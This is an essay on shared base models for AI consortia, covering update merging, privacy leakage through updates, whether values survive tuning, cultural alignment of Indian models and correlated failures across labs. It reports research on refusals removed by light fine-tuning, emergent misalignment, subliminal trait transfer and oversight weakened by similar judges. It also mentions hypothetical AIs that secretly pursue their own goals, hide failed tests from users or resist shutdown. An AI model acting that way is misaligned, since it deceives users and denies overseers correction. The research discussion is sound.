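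The clearest finding was that the result got about a third worse when the teams halved the number of merges but kept the total amount of training the same, according to AI Alliance. In DiLoCo, merging a twentieth as often made the result only 2.9% worse. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the project's summary does not specify which measure got a third worse.

One possible explanation is that Tapestry merged very few times to begin with. DiLoCo's workers still merged 64 times when they trained for 1,000 steps between merges, while Tapestry's Indian site took in only a couple of updates from its Australian partner. Cutting a run from four merges to two brings it close to merging only once, at the end, which Douillard and colleagues describe as a poor choice. Data from different institutions may also pull a model in more directions than clusters of web pages do.

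The Indian site merged so little because it had more computing power and a better network, and had finished its data before its partner could send much. A consortium of unequal members would face this problem all the time. If Aster's machines were four times as fast as Birch's, Aster could wait for Birch after every 500 steps, but its chips would sit idle for three quarters of the time. It could keep training without waiting, but it would learn little from Birch, whose updates would be out of date when they arrived. Or Aster could do 2,000 steps for every 500 at Birch, which would keep both members' chips busy but let Aster's copy drift further from the base before each merge.

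The third, more encouraging finding was that when one site lost its connection, the other kept training on the latest update it had, and no site waited for another longer than a set limit. Universities and public computing centres will need this, since they can't promise their machines will always be available.

The published work that AI Alliance relies on mostly concerns data centres under one owner. But according to the project's website, Tapestry has to train across institutions with no common employer, jurisdiction or hardware. In its next phase, planned for September to November, the project is supposed to expand from two sites to many and find out how often very unequal sites should merge. AI Alliance had reported no results from this phase on its blog by 5 November.

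Three American nuclear weapons laboratories have done something similar. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* reports that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built a prototype language model by averaging the labs' weights after each phase of training, without exchanging their datasets. They had to agree on how to prepare the data, and signed one memorandum covering data management and the transfer of weights. Their task is easier than Tapestry's because they work for the same government agency and want the model for the same purposes.

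Even if Tapestry's merging works well, it may miss much of what members learn. The plan leaves post-training to each member, so the updates that return to the base would come mainly from continued pretraining on local data. Cursor built its coding models on Moonshot AI's Kimi, using continued pretraining on code and much longer reinforcement learning. Under Tapestry's plan, it could have sent back the improvements from continued pretraining, but those from reinforcement learning would have stayed in its own product.

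Members could also try to merge those results, but this would be harder. Aster rewards its agent for finishing a task without bothering the user, whereas Birch rewards its assistant for asking about symptoms before it gives advice. Averaging the two models might produce one that does neither properly.

### What an update can reveal

Birch's patient records never leave its servers, but it computes its update from them, and the update can carry traces of what they contain. Training raises the probability of the text it uses. Anyone with both the old base and Birch's update can test a guess by comparing the two models:

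score = log P(text | base + update) − log P(text | base)

Suppose the text names a patient and a diagnosis. The old base gives it a probability of one in a billion, and the updated model one in a million. The text has become a thousand times more likely, which suggests that Birch trained on it or on something very similar. A member could test thousands of such guesses automatically.

Wampler lists memorisation of private data among the project's hard problems, according to AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*. Tapestry's provisional security group plans to study how much information updates leak and to consider several protections listed on AI Alliance's technical website.

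One is secure aggregation, which lets the maintainer see only the sum of the updates. In the earlier example, Aster's update was +0.4 and Birch's was −0.2. They could agree on a secret number, say 5, which Aster adds and Birch subtracts. The maintainer receives 5.4 and −5.2, which don't reveal the individual updates but still add up to 0.2 and average 0.1. With only two members this doesn't hide much, because Aster can subtract its own 0.4 from the total and recover Birch's update. It works better with twenty members, because Aster could then recover only the sum of the other nineteen updates.

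Secure aggregation also conflicts with the review step. A maintainer that sees only the sum of members' updates can't inspect Birch's update for faults or credit Birch for a good one. Tapestry wants both protections, so it will have to decide which takes priority or find a way for someone to inspect updates inside protected hardware.

Another option is differential privacy. During training, the member limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds random noise, which makes it hard to tell whether a given record was in the training data. The noise also obscures rare cases, which are part of the reason a consortium wants local data. The base might learn very little from a clinic's handful of cases of an unusual tropical disease. Shi and colleagues point out that each of FlexOlmo's data owners can decide whether to use differential privacy, so a member with patient records could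 accept this loss while a member with public reports avoided it.

Some data may be better left out of the weights. Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined, one of Tapestry's partners, proposes that a model query the owner's data when a user asks a question, and receive an insight rather than a copy of the data. OpenMined is building such a system for 70 news organisations in Indonesia. The owner can refuse a query or withdraw the data later. But the model retains nothing from the data and can use it only while the owner's server is running.

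### Moving to a new base

A successful merge produces a new base, and each member then has to decide whether to move its products onto it. A member can move them in two ways, as with the repaired base in the earlier example.

The easiest way is to add the old update to the new base. This may work if the base has changed only a little, but Aster's update was a set of corrections to the old base's weights. In the toy model that multiplies two weights, suppose Aster raised the first weight from 1 to 2 to get an output of 2. If the second weight has moved from 1 to 1.5 in the new base, adding 1 to the first weight now gives an output of 3. A real model has billions of these dependencies, so Aster would have to test the result thoroughly and probably train it some more.

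The safer way is to repeat the post-training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's training used about 5.7 times as much computing as Kimi's, if the reported 85% share is right. If a shared base of that size came out every quarter and Cursor repeated its training each time, in a year it would use nearly 23 times the computing needed to train one base. The second attempt should take less work than the first, since the company already has its data, its practice tasks and a recipe that works. But Birch's doctors would take about as long to recheck the medical answers each time.

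So members would probably skip versions, which would make merging less effective. Suppose the base has reached version 6 while Birch is still training from version 3. Birch's update is a list of changes to version 3, and some of them may undo or exaggerate what other members have added since. The maintainer could give old updates less weight, but that would waste some of Birch's work. It could instead ask Birch to repeat its training on version 6 before contributing, but that would give small members a good reason not to contribute at all.

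A consortium could merge every few hours during a training run, which helps the base, and publish a stable version only once a year, because frequent releases burden the members. Members would then wait longer for each other's improvements, and they would need machines free for the joint run as well as for their own products.

NVIDIA's coalition mostly avoids these problems because its members send back training material instead of weights. A practice task for coding agents works with any base model, and NVIDIA can mix it with other members' contributions in one ordinary training run, without averaging any weights. But members can only contribute material they are willing and legally able to share. Birch could contribute invented patient cases for practice, but not its records.

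## Whether values in the base survive tuning, and whether they can be changed later

Members send improvements back to the base through updates, but values mostly pass from the base to the members. Every member that downloads W also gets whatever preferences W's builders trained into it, on purpose or by accident.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants a shared base to give its members common values. If the base's values survive the members' tuning, products from many companies will behave consistently, but a few people at the maintainer will have decided how. If tuning replaces those values, the builders won't have imposed their values on any member, but the members won't have gained common values from the base.

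A toy formula makes the conflict clearer. Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how cautious a model is, and a share r of the base's score survives tuning:

member's score = r × base's score + (1 − r) × the score the member wants

W scores 80. Aster wants 20 for its coding agent, and Birch wants 60 for its medical assistant.

| Share that survives (r) | Aster's model | Birch's model | Gap between them |
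|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 25% | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| 75% | 65 | 75 | 10 |
| 100% | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The two products can become more alike only if each lab's model moves further from the one that lab wanted, so no value of r gives both full consistency and full local control.

But a real model has many values, and r could differ for each. Supporters of a shared base can therefore reply that it should fix a few minimum rules, with r close to 100%, and leave everything else to the members, with r close to zero. Whether anyone can build such a base depends on what tuning does to the values already in a model.

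In describing Project Tapestry, AI Alliance tells members that they can apply their own alignment to their derivatives and that "Those choices never leak into the shared global base." This is plausible for tuning that members keep to themselves, but harder to believe for the updates they send back. Those updates come from continued pretraining on local data, such as newspapers and court rulings, which reflect a country's values as well as its language.

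### Values that last

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that values in a base can survive tuning. It compares four models with 6.9 billion weights each that differed only in what their pretraining data contained about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. The team added machine-written documents to the data for two of the models, making up about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either well or badly when the stakes were high.

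They then gave the models 4,174 test questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The added documents covered the scenarios in questions drawn from articles, but not in those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

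| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect extended to scenarios that the added documents had not covered.

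All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action on 34% of the article questions, while the model with good examples did so on 9%. So most of the difference between the two bases survived. But the model trained on stories of bad AIs did better than the ordinary one, so values don't always pass through post-training unchanged. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

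The safety examples in this post-training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests from users, and hardly any involved deception or the pursuit of power. The experiment therefore shows what happens when later training barely addresses a value, rather than when it trains against that value. That case matters because Aster's work on repairing programs might never address whether a model should resist shutdown. But the post-training also left out the long reinforcement learning that used most of Cursor's computing, and a 6.9-billion-weight model choosing between two written options is very different from an agent with access to a company's servers.

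*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found a weaker effect before post-training. It put examples of the desired character into pretraining from the first token, in models with about 3 billion weights. At the end of pretraining, the model trained on these examples scored 52.1% on a test of constitutional values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after fine-tuning designed to connect the model to that character.

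The maintainer of a shared base may therefore need the members' help to preserve the values it trains in. It could put good values into W and still see little of them in Aster's product if Aster used a different kind of fine-tuning. Tests on W alone could also miss a tendency that post-training brings out.

*Language Models Resist Alignment*, by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, offers a theory of why early values might last. They argue that models are "elastic", meaning that further training after fine-tuning pulls them back towards what they learned in pretraining. They attribute this to pretraining using far more text than fine-tuning, so that a model disturbed by new training first loses what it learned from the smaller dataset. They trained models to give safe answers or write positive film reviews, then trained them on opposite examples. Models with more of the first training lost it faster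 during the second. Tice and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data.

Elasticity would preserve good and bad values alike. A minimum rule that the maintainer had deliberately built into pretraining on a large scale would survive, but so would any cultural slant in the web pages, which nobody had chosen. A rule added to the base in a short final stage could be among the first things lost.

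### Values that tuning removes

Since 2023, several research groups have removed safety behaviour from finished models with light fine-tuning. Training on a few hundred examples of compliance with harmful requests, and sometimes far fewer, can make a model stop refusing. Even harmless-looking training data can weaken refusals somewhat. Companies had mostly added these refusals in post-training, so the results fit the theory of elasticity fairly well, but they don't show that values from pretraining would disappear as easily.

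But Tice and colleagues found that even late training could change a base considerably. They took a base that had trained on 550 billion tokens and gave it 1 billion more, half from stories of AIs behaving well and half repeated from earlier training. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had trained on stories of good behavior throughout. Stories of AIs behaving badly had a larger effect on the base when they came late.

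A maintainer could use this method to repair an existing base, but any member that continues pretraining its own copy could use it too. If a late addition of a fifth of a percent can move a model this far towards good behaviour, a similar amount could probably move it away again. Nobody knows how much data that would take with a trillion-weight model, or after months of reinforcement learning.

Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining also gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave worse in unrelated situations. A member might therefore damage the base's values by accident, by training it on carelessly prepared data.

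Late changes also seem to work on more than one kind of base. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) used continued pretraining to give models from several families a greater regard for the welfare of people, the natural world and AIs. It compared them with models trained on the same number of tokens about neutral subjects, so the extra training alone does not explain the difference. But it warns that a strong score on its tests does not show how deep the change goes.

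### Whether a base can fix only a few rules

A base with a few fixed rules would need a high r for those rules, even when a member trains against them, and a low r for everything else. None of these experiments achieves this, and the rules share weights with the local values.

The plan looks more realistic if the members agree with the rules. If Aster and Birch both want a model that won't help anyone make a biological weapon, neither will try to remove that rule. It then only has to survive training on other subjects, and *Alignment Pretraining* gives some reason to think it could. A member that held the weights and wanted to remove the rule probably could.

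The maintainer could test each derivative and withhold its approval, or the next version of the base, from members whose models failed. AI Alliance has provisional groups for this kind of work. One will set the evidence members must produce before anyone accepts their safety claims, and another will develop "safety-preservation constraints". A third, called Sovereign Alignment, will help members adapt the base to their own values and institutions. Testing derivatives and penalising failures is a more dependable way to maintain a minimum rule than relying on the weights to preserve it, but it limits members' control because someone else decides whether a derivative's behaviour is acceptable.

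Even short rules that seem uncontroversial need interpretation. Under the rule "Never help a person to harm themselves", the base might refuse to tell one of Birch's nurses how much morphine will ease a dying man's breathing, and Birch would then have to weaken the rule. If the maintainer adds an exception for medical use, it has to decide which countries' medical practice the exception covers. The maintainer would still make far fewer such decisions than if it fixed every value, and members could reasonably accept that.

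### Models built for India

A base passes on habits and assumptions from its pretraining text as well as deliberate rules. Members that build models for their own countries want to replace many of these habits and assumptions. India offers the best test so far, because developers there have already tuned several foreign bases for local use.

Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models made for India with six global ones. They used 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion differs, and measured how closely each model's answers matched the answers people gave in each country. The similarity runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical answers. They then calculated each model's tilt:

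tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the US)

The division makes tilts comparable across questions, because a model can't lean far towards either country when the two nearly agree. Suppose Indian and American answers to a question have a similarity of 0.5, and a model's answers have a similarity of 0.60 to India's and 0.71 to America's. The model's tilt is (0.60 − 0.71) ÷ 0.5 = −0.22, or 22% of the way from neutral to fully American.

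Sarvam-M, the best-performing Indian model in the study, leaned significantly towards American opinion on average. Sarvam built it on a base model from Mistral, and both companies are founders of the Nemotron Coalition. Two more of the Indian models also leaned significantly towards American opinion. The other three were close to neutral, and none leaned significantly towards Indian opinion.

The team also placed the models on a map of national values, using ten questions from the World Values Survey on topics such as the importance of God. With ordinary prompts, every Indian model was further from the average Indian than the average American was. A model can be far from both countries, so this doesn't show that the models' values are American. With some other prompts, Sarvam-M came closer to India than the United States is, but the Mistral model it was built on was closer still.

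Tuning for India also often failed to add knowledge of the country. Agarwal and colleagues compared four of the models with their base models on 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs.

| Base | Indian model | Base's score | Indian model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Gajendra | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 | Airavata | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

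Three of the four got worse. In a separate experiment, 115 Indian participants wrote short pieces about subjects such as their favourite festival, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both models added Westernised or exotic touches to the writing.

Part of the explanation may be that foreign values in the bases survived Indian tuning. But on the opinion questions, Sarvam-M leaned further towards America than its base did, so its tuning must have added to that lean, perhaps because the tuning data included text from American models. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, especially for pretraining.

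It is also unclear whether a model should match national opinion. In the survey, 53% of Indians said military rule would be a somewhat or very good way to govern the country, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M gave the answer "very bad" a probability of 98%, which matches neither country well, but many Indians would probably not want their model to recommend military rule. The developer still has to choose which local values to follow.

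In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why tuning may not change a base's cultural slant. They used a model to label 5.6 million pieces of training data and found cultural content in 65% of a pretraining collection, 12% of a popular instruction dataset, 18% of a human preference dataset, and less than 1% of a reasoning dataset. Post-training concentrates on subjects such as mathematics and code, where culture rarely comes up. Tice and colleagues used the same instruction dataset in their experiment.

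The 65% is probably too high for most real models, because the sample gave small languages far more weight than they have on the web. People also disagreed quite often about which texts counted as cultural. But the drop to under 1% is too large for either problem to explain. If hardly any of a member's tuning data deals with, say, how an adult son should talk to his father, the model will have to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

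Members can collect better data. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 68% of the sample from the Aya dataset, which volunteers in many countries wrote. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, the founding director of BharatGen, wants Indian developers to control much more than tuning. In the magazine Shaastra, he lists the data, the architecture and the training process alongside "the values embedded in post-training". A member of a shared base would have to share control of some of these with the other members.

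### What Tapestry found

Project Tapestry tried cultural tuning as part of its first milestone, when teams continued a model's pretraining on culturally grounded data. This changed the model's answers to surveys about values but didn't significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. AI Alliance lists this result under "What didn't work" and has made closing the gap one of three main tasks for the project's next phase. In a press release a month later, AI Alliance described the work more favourably, saying teams had "demonstrated cultural alignment" by modifying a model to better understand Indian and Vietnamese culture.

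Both statements could be true, since a model can learn about a culture without acting on its values. After such training, Birch's assistant might agree in a survey that families should make medical decisions together, but still tell a frightened young woman to decide for herself.

The result suggests that tuning changes what a model says more easily than how it behaves. But the training may have been too short, or the open-ended test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small change. AI Alliance's summary doesn't give the size of either effect, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

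Microsoft Research's *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* makes the same distinction, arguing that multiple-choice tests measure what a model knows about values rather than the values it follows. This criticism applies to much of the evidence in both directions. Most of the results for the Indian models came from survey or multiple-choice questions, and every test question in *Alignment Pretraining* offered two options. The writing experiment with Indian participants is more convincing in this respect because it measured what people wrote with the models' help.

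Models can also impose values on text they process. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) reports that early models, before extensive fine-tuning, sometimes overwrote or reversed the values in their input. If the base does this, its summary of an Indian law or a Hindi short story could change the values in the original, and a survey wouldn't reveal the problem.

### From one version to the next

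The experiments so far cover at most a few stages of training. In them, some values persisted when later training didn't address them, but this doesn't show that a value would last ten years while people tried to remove it. Since a billion tokens can change a small base substantially, the obstacles to changing a value later may be mostly economic and political.

The maintainer can unintentionally carry old values into a new base by training it on text that older models wrote. Training on such text is already normal practice. Tice and colleagues used six models, including ones from NVIDIA, OpenAI and Google, to write about 15 million documents, and used Claude to write their test questions. If other labs follow this method, existing models will write both the moral examples a new base learns from and the questions that test whether it has learned them.

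Filtering the training text may not be enough to stop one model's traits from passing to another. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, but the effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different bases.

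A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why the base matters:

- number score = a + b
- owl score = b

The weights a and b both start at 0. Training the first copy to have a high owl score raises b to 1, which also raises its number score to 1. A second copy trains only to match that number score. Since a and b affect the number score equally, training raises both to 0.5. The second copy's owl score is then 0.5, although its training data never mentioned owls. In a model with a different base, the owl score might depend on another weight that training on the numbers doesn't change.

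Derivatives of a shared base are unusually exposed to this because they all have the same starting point. Suppose Aster's agent has learned to hide failed tests from users, and Aster contributes records of the agent's work to the next version. The maintainer deletes every record in which the agent hides something. The remaining records could still pass on some of the habit, even though none of them shows it. Pretraining the next base from new random weights should largely prevent this hidden transfer, though the new model could still learn from anything visible in the records. Tapestry plans to keep merging updates into an existing base, which would leave hidden transfer possible.

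*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, also from 2025, includes people in the loop. Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues propose that models learn beliefs from people, people take those beliefs back from the models, and each side treats the other's agreement as fresh evidence. The following simplified example shows how certainty could grow:

1. Ten people each have one independent piece of evidence about a question.
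2. A model learns from all of them, so it combines ten pieces.
3. Each person adds the model's ten to their own one and counts eleven, although the model had already included theirs.
4. The next model learns from ten people who each seem to have eleven pieces, and combines 110.
5. Each person adds these to their eleven and counts 121.

There were only ten pieces of evidence, and if they happened to be misleading, everyone would now be very sure of something false.

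Qiu and colleagues explored the idea with a mathematical model and with simulations in which language models played the people. The group's range of ideas narrowed in the simulations. They also found that the variety of concepts in real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models dropped suddenly after some new versions came out, and stayed lower.

This is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. Language models may copy one another more readily than people do, and people also learn from their own lives, from books and from friends who disagree with them. The drop in concepts discussed in the conversations could have come from changes in who used the models or why, and talking about fewer concepts is different from holding fewer beliefs. The study shows how lock-in could begin, but its data can't show that lock-in would be permanent.

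A shared base might strengthen the loop, because people who compared Aster's answer with Birch's could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Separate bases would help only as far as they differed, and labs that sell to similar customers and read each other's research may end up with similar values even without sharing weights.

Products entrench the base's behavior in a more ordinary way. Suppose W tends to add a warning whenever someone mentions two medicines together, and Birch's clinics have software that looks for the warning and alerts a doctor. Other members find the warning irritating and want it removed, but if the maintainer removes it, Birch's alerts stop working. Each year, more software will depend on some behavior of the base, making that behavior harder to change even if nobody particularly likes it.

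Companies change bases when they have enough reason to, as Cursor did when it moved on from Kimi. A member that holds the weights can also fork the model. Entrenchment would be more serious if the maintainer kept the weights to itself, because only the maintainer could change them.

The rules for amending a shared list of values could make the list even harder to change. Suppose eight founders agree on the list and require a two-thirds vote of the members for any change. Once there are 50 members, a change needs 34 votes, so 17 members can keep a rule that the other 33 want to drop. A high threshold protects members from sudden changes, but it also gives the founders' choices an advantage over later members' choices.

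The founders could reverse that advantage by having each rule expire after, say, five years unless two thirds of the members voted to keep it. This would be reasonable for rules about the base's tone or its advice about family life, since members are likely to change their minds about these. But setting an expiry date on the rule against helping with biological weapons would be reckless, because any 17 members could end the rule by refusing to renew it.

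## Whether models built on one base fail together

Models built on a shared base inherit its mistakes along with its values. An unnoticed mistake could appear in every member's products at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Keeping several bases protects against this only if separately built models make different mistakes, and models from different labs may be more alike than expected.

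### Five labs and one fault

Suppose five labs each release a model, and each model has a 1% chance of a grave fault that no one has caught. If the faults are independent:

- chance that at least one model is faulty = 1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9%
- chance that all five are faulty = 0.01^5 = one in ten billion

If five labs share a base that has a 1% chance of being faulty, and every fault comes from that base, their models are either all faulty or all sound. The chance that at least one model is faulty is therefore 1%, and so is the chance that all five are.

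Real labs would fall somewhere in between. Let c be the chance of a fault in whatever the labs have in common, and q the chance that a lab adds a fault of its own:

- chance that at least one is faulty = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^5
- chance that all five are faulty = c + (1 − c)q^5

If a tenth of each model's risk is shared, c is 0.1% and q is about 0.9%. The table gives results for this case and some others.

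| Source of the faults | At least one model faulty | All five faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab separately | 4.9% | One in ten billion |
| A tenth of the risk is common | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Half of the risk is common | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| All from the base | 1% | 1% |
| All from the base, after joint testing cuts the risk to 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The first four rows have the same average number of faulty models, 0.05 per group of five labs. Sharing only changes whether faulty models occur one at a time or all together.

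Which column matters depends on the fault. Suppose the fault is that a model will explain how to make a dangerous virus. Someone who wants the recipe can try all five models and needs an answer from only one, so the first column matters and a common base helps. Scher's urn describes this kind of danger. Now suppose the fault is that a model gives false information about a medicine. If only Birch's model has this fault, a clinic that checks prescriptions with another lab's model may catch the error, and Birch's customers can switch to a rival while Birch repairs its product. Here the second column matters, and a common base raises the chance that all five models have the fault from one in ten billion to one in a hundred.

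Other faults are harder to classify. If one model secretly resisted shutdown, it might cause a disaster by itself, or people might contain it with the help of four sound models. People who disagree about this could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether labs should share a base.

The best argument for pooling is that five labs testing one base together might catch faults that each would miss alone. The first four rows leave this out. The last row includes it by assuming that joint testing cuts the risk from 1% to 0.2%. Compared with independent labs, at least one faulty model is then about 25 times less likely, and the average number of faulty models is five times lower. But the chance that all five fail is still 20 million times higher, and no realistic amount of testing would bring it down to the one in ten billion for independent labs.

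That comparison is unfair to the shared base because it assumes that separate labs have nothing in common. If they already share a tenth of their risk, perhaps because they all trained on the same false web pages, all five will be faulty 0.1% of the time. A shared base does better in both columns once testing gets its risk below 0.1%. If separate labs already share half of their risk, testing only has to cut the shared base's risk by more than half. The case against a shared base is therefore weaker when separately built models are more alike.

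Joint testing of the base can't catch faults that the labs add later. Suppose five labs build on the same base, each model has a 1% chance of being faulty, and half of that risk comes from the base. If joint testing halves the base's share, the chance that all five models are faulty falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. The chance that at least one is faulty falls only from 3.0% to 2.7%, because most of that risk comes from the five separate rounds of post-training.

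### When everyone adopts the better tool

Sharing can make decisions worse even when the shared tool has no serious flaw and is more accurate than what it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the applicants, either with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available.

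A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. One outstanding person applies, along with many ordinary applicants. The algorithm identifies her 90% of the time. Each firm's recruiters identify her 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of those at other firms. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
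| Firm uses its recruiters | 48% | 44% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 54% | 45% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45% chance of hiring her, compared with 48% if both had kept their recruiters, and the chance that either firm hires her falls from 96% to 90%. If the algorithm misses her for one firm, it misses her for both, whereas the second firm's own recruiters might still have found her.

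Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is more general. However good the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that will lead both firms into this trap, provided two conditions hold:

- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better, on average, than its second.
- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

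Both conditions always hold in one standard mathematical model of ranking errors, but they can fail in others. In one well-known model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

The losses in their examples are fairly small. In one, two firms do about 4% worse with the algorithm than with their recruiters. In another, three firms average 0.551 each with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. An algorithm that is much better than the recruiters is also worth sharing. In the simplified example, an algorithm that spotted the outstanding applicant 97% of the time would beat two independent sets of recruiters.

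Later work suggests the danger may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, warns against relying on the analogy with single-crop farming. It questions whether using one algorithm makes it more likely that every employer will reject the same person.

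The theorem applies only partly to AI labs, because Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms receive exactly the same ranking, whereas Aster and Birch would each tune their own copy of the base. The theorem fits best where people use AI to search for something rare, such as a promising drug or a security hole in a widely used program. If five labs' research agents all overlook the same molecule, nobody tests it or discovers the mistake.

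### How alike separate models already are

Separately trained models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models from 15 companies answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second collection, of 349 open models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

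Random choice is a low bar, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Accuracy also complicates comparisons, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with the second problem by measuring how much agreement is left after allowing for accuracy:

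similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-choice questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Independent models would score 0. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers don't count as complete opposites.

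Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. If that continues, labs will find it harder to get independent checks as their models improve.

They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. When Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model marked open-ended answers, it accepted 71% of those from a much smaller Qwen2.5 model and 67% from one of Meta's Llama models. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model only 41%. If Birch used a similar model to check its medical answers, the checker would probably accept too many wrong ones.

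Part of the measured similarity may reflect how hard the questions are. In a true-or-false test where half the questions are so easy that every model gets them right, and half so hard that every model guesses, each model would score 75%, and any two would agree on 75% of the questions. The formula would give them a similarity of 0.33, although their guesses are independent. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added question difficulty to the calculations, the correlations found by Kim's and Goel's methods shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

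But correcting for difficulty can hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because the calculation counted every weakness the models shared as question difficulty. The similarity reappeared as they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues don't know whether difficulty or real similarity explains the agreement in the wider data. Goel and colleagues had used a simpler check for difficulty and thought it explained little of their result.

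The reason two models fail together matters to a consortium deciding how many bases to build, because separate bases can't prevent errors on questions so hard that every model gets them wrong. It hardly matters to a clinic, since a second opinion from another model doesn't help if both are wrong.

Recent frontier models seem to be especially alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

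independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For three judges, this gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. Across six frontier models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40).

The correlation between frontier models and small open models was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five small models to the six frontier ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But adding different judges doesn't help much if they are often wrong. The combined group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the questions, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

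The pattern extends beyond tests with fixed answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research. An event that surprises everyone will also make any group's errors look alike.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models solved 224 programming problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Having five programs vote on the answer improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. In a well-known experiment from the 1980s, students at two universities each wrote their own version of the same program, and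 these versions also failed together too often for the failures to be independent.

Models can also resemble one another where there is no right answer. Jiang and colleagues made the best-known claim of this kind in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. Of the responses that Jiang's team shared with them, 90% used a river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest included many rarer ideas.

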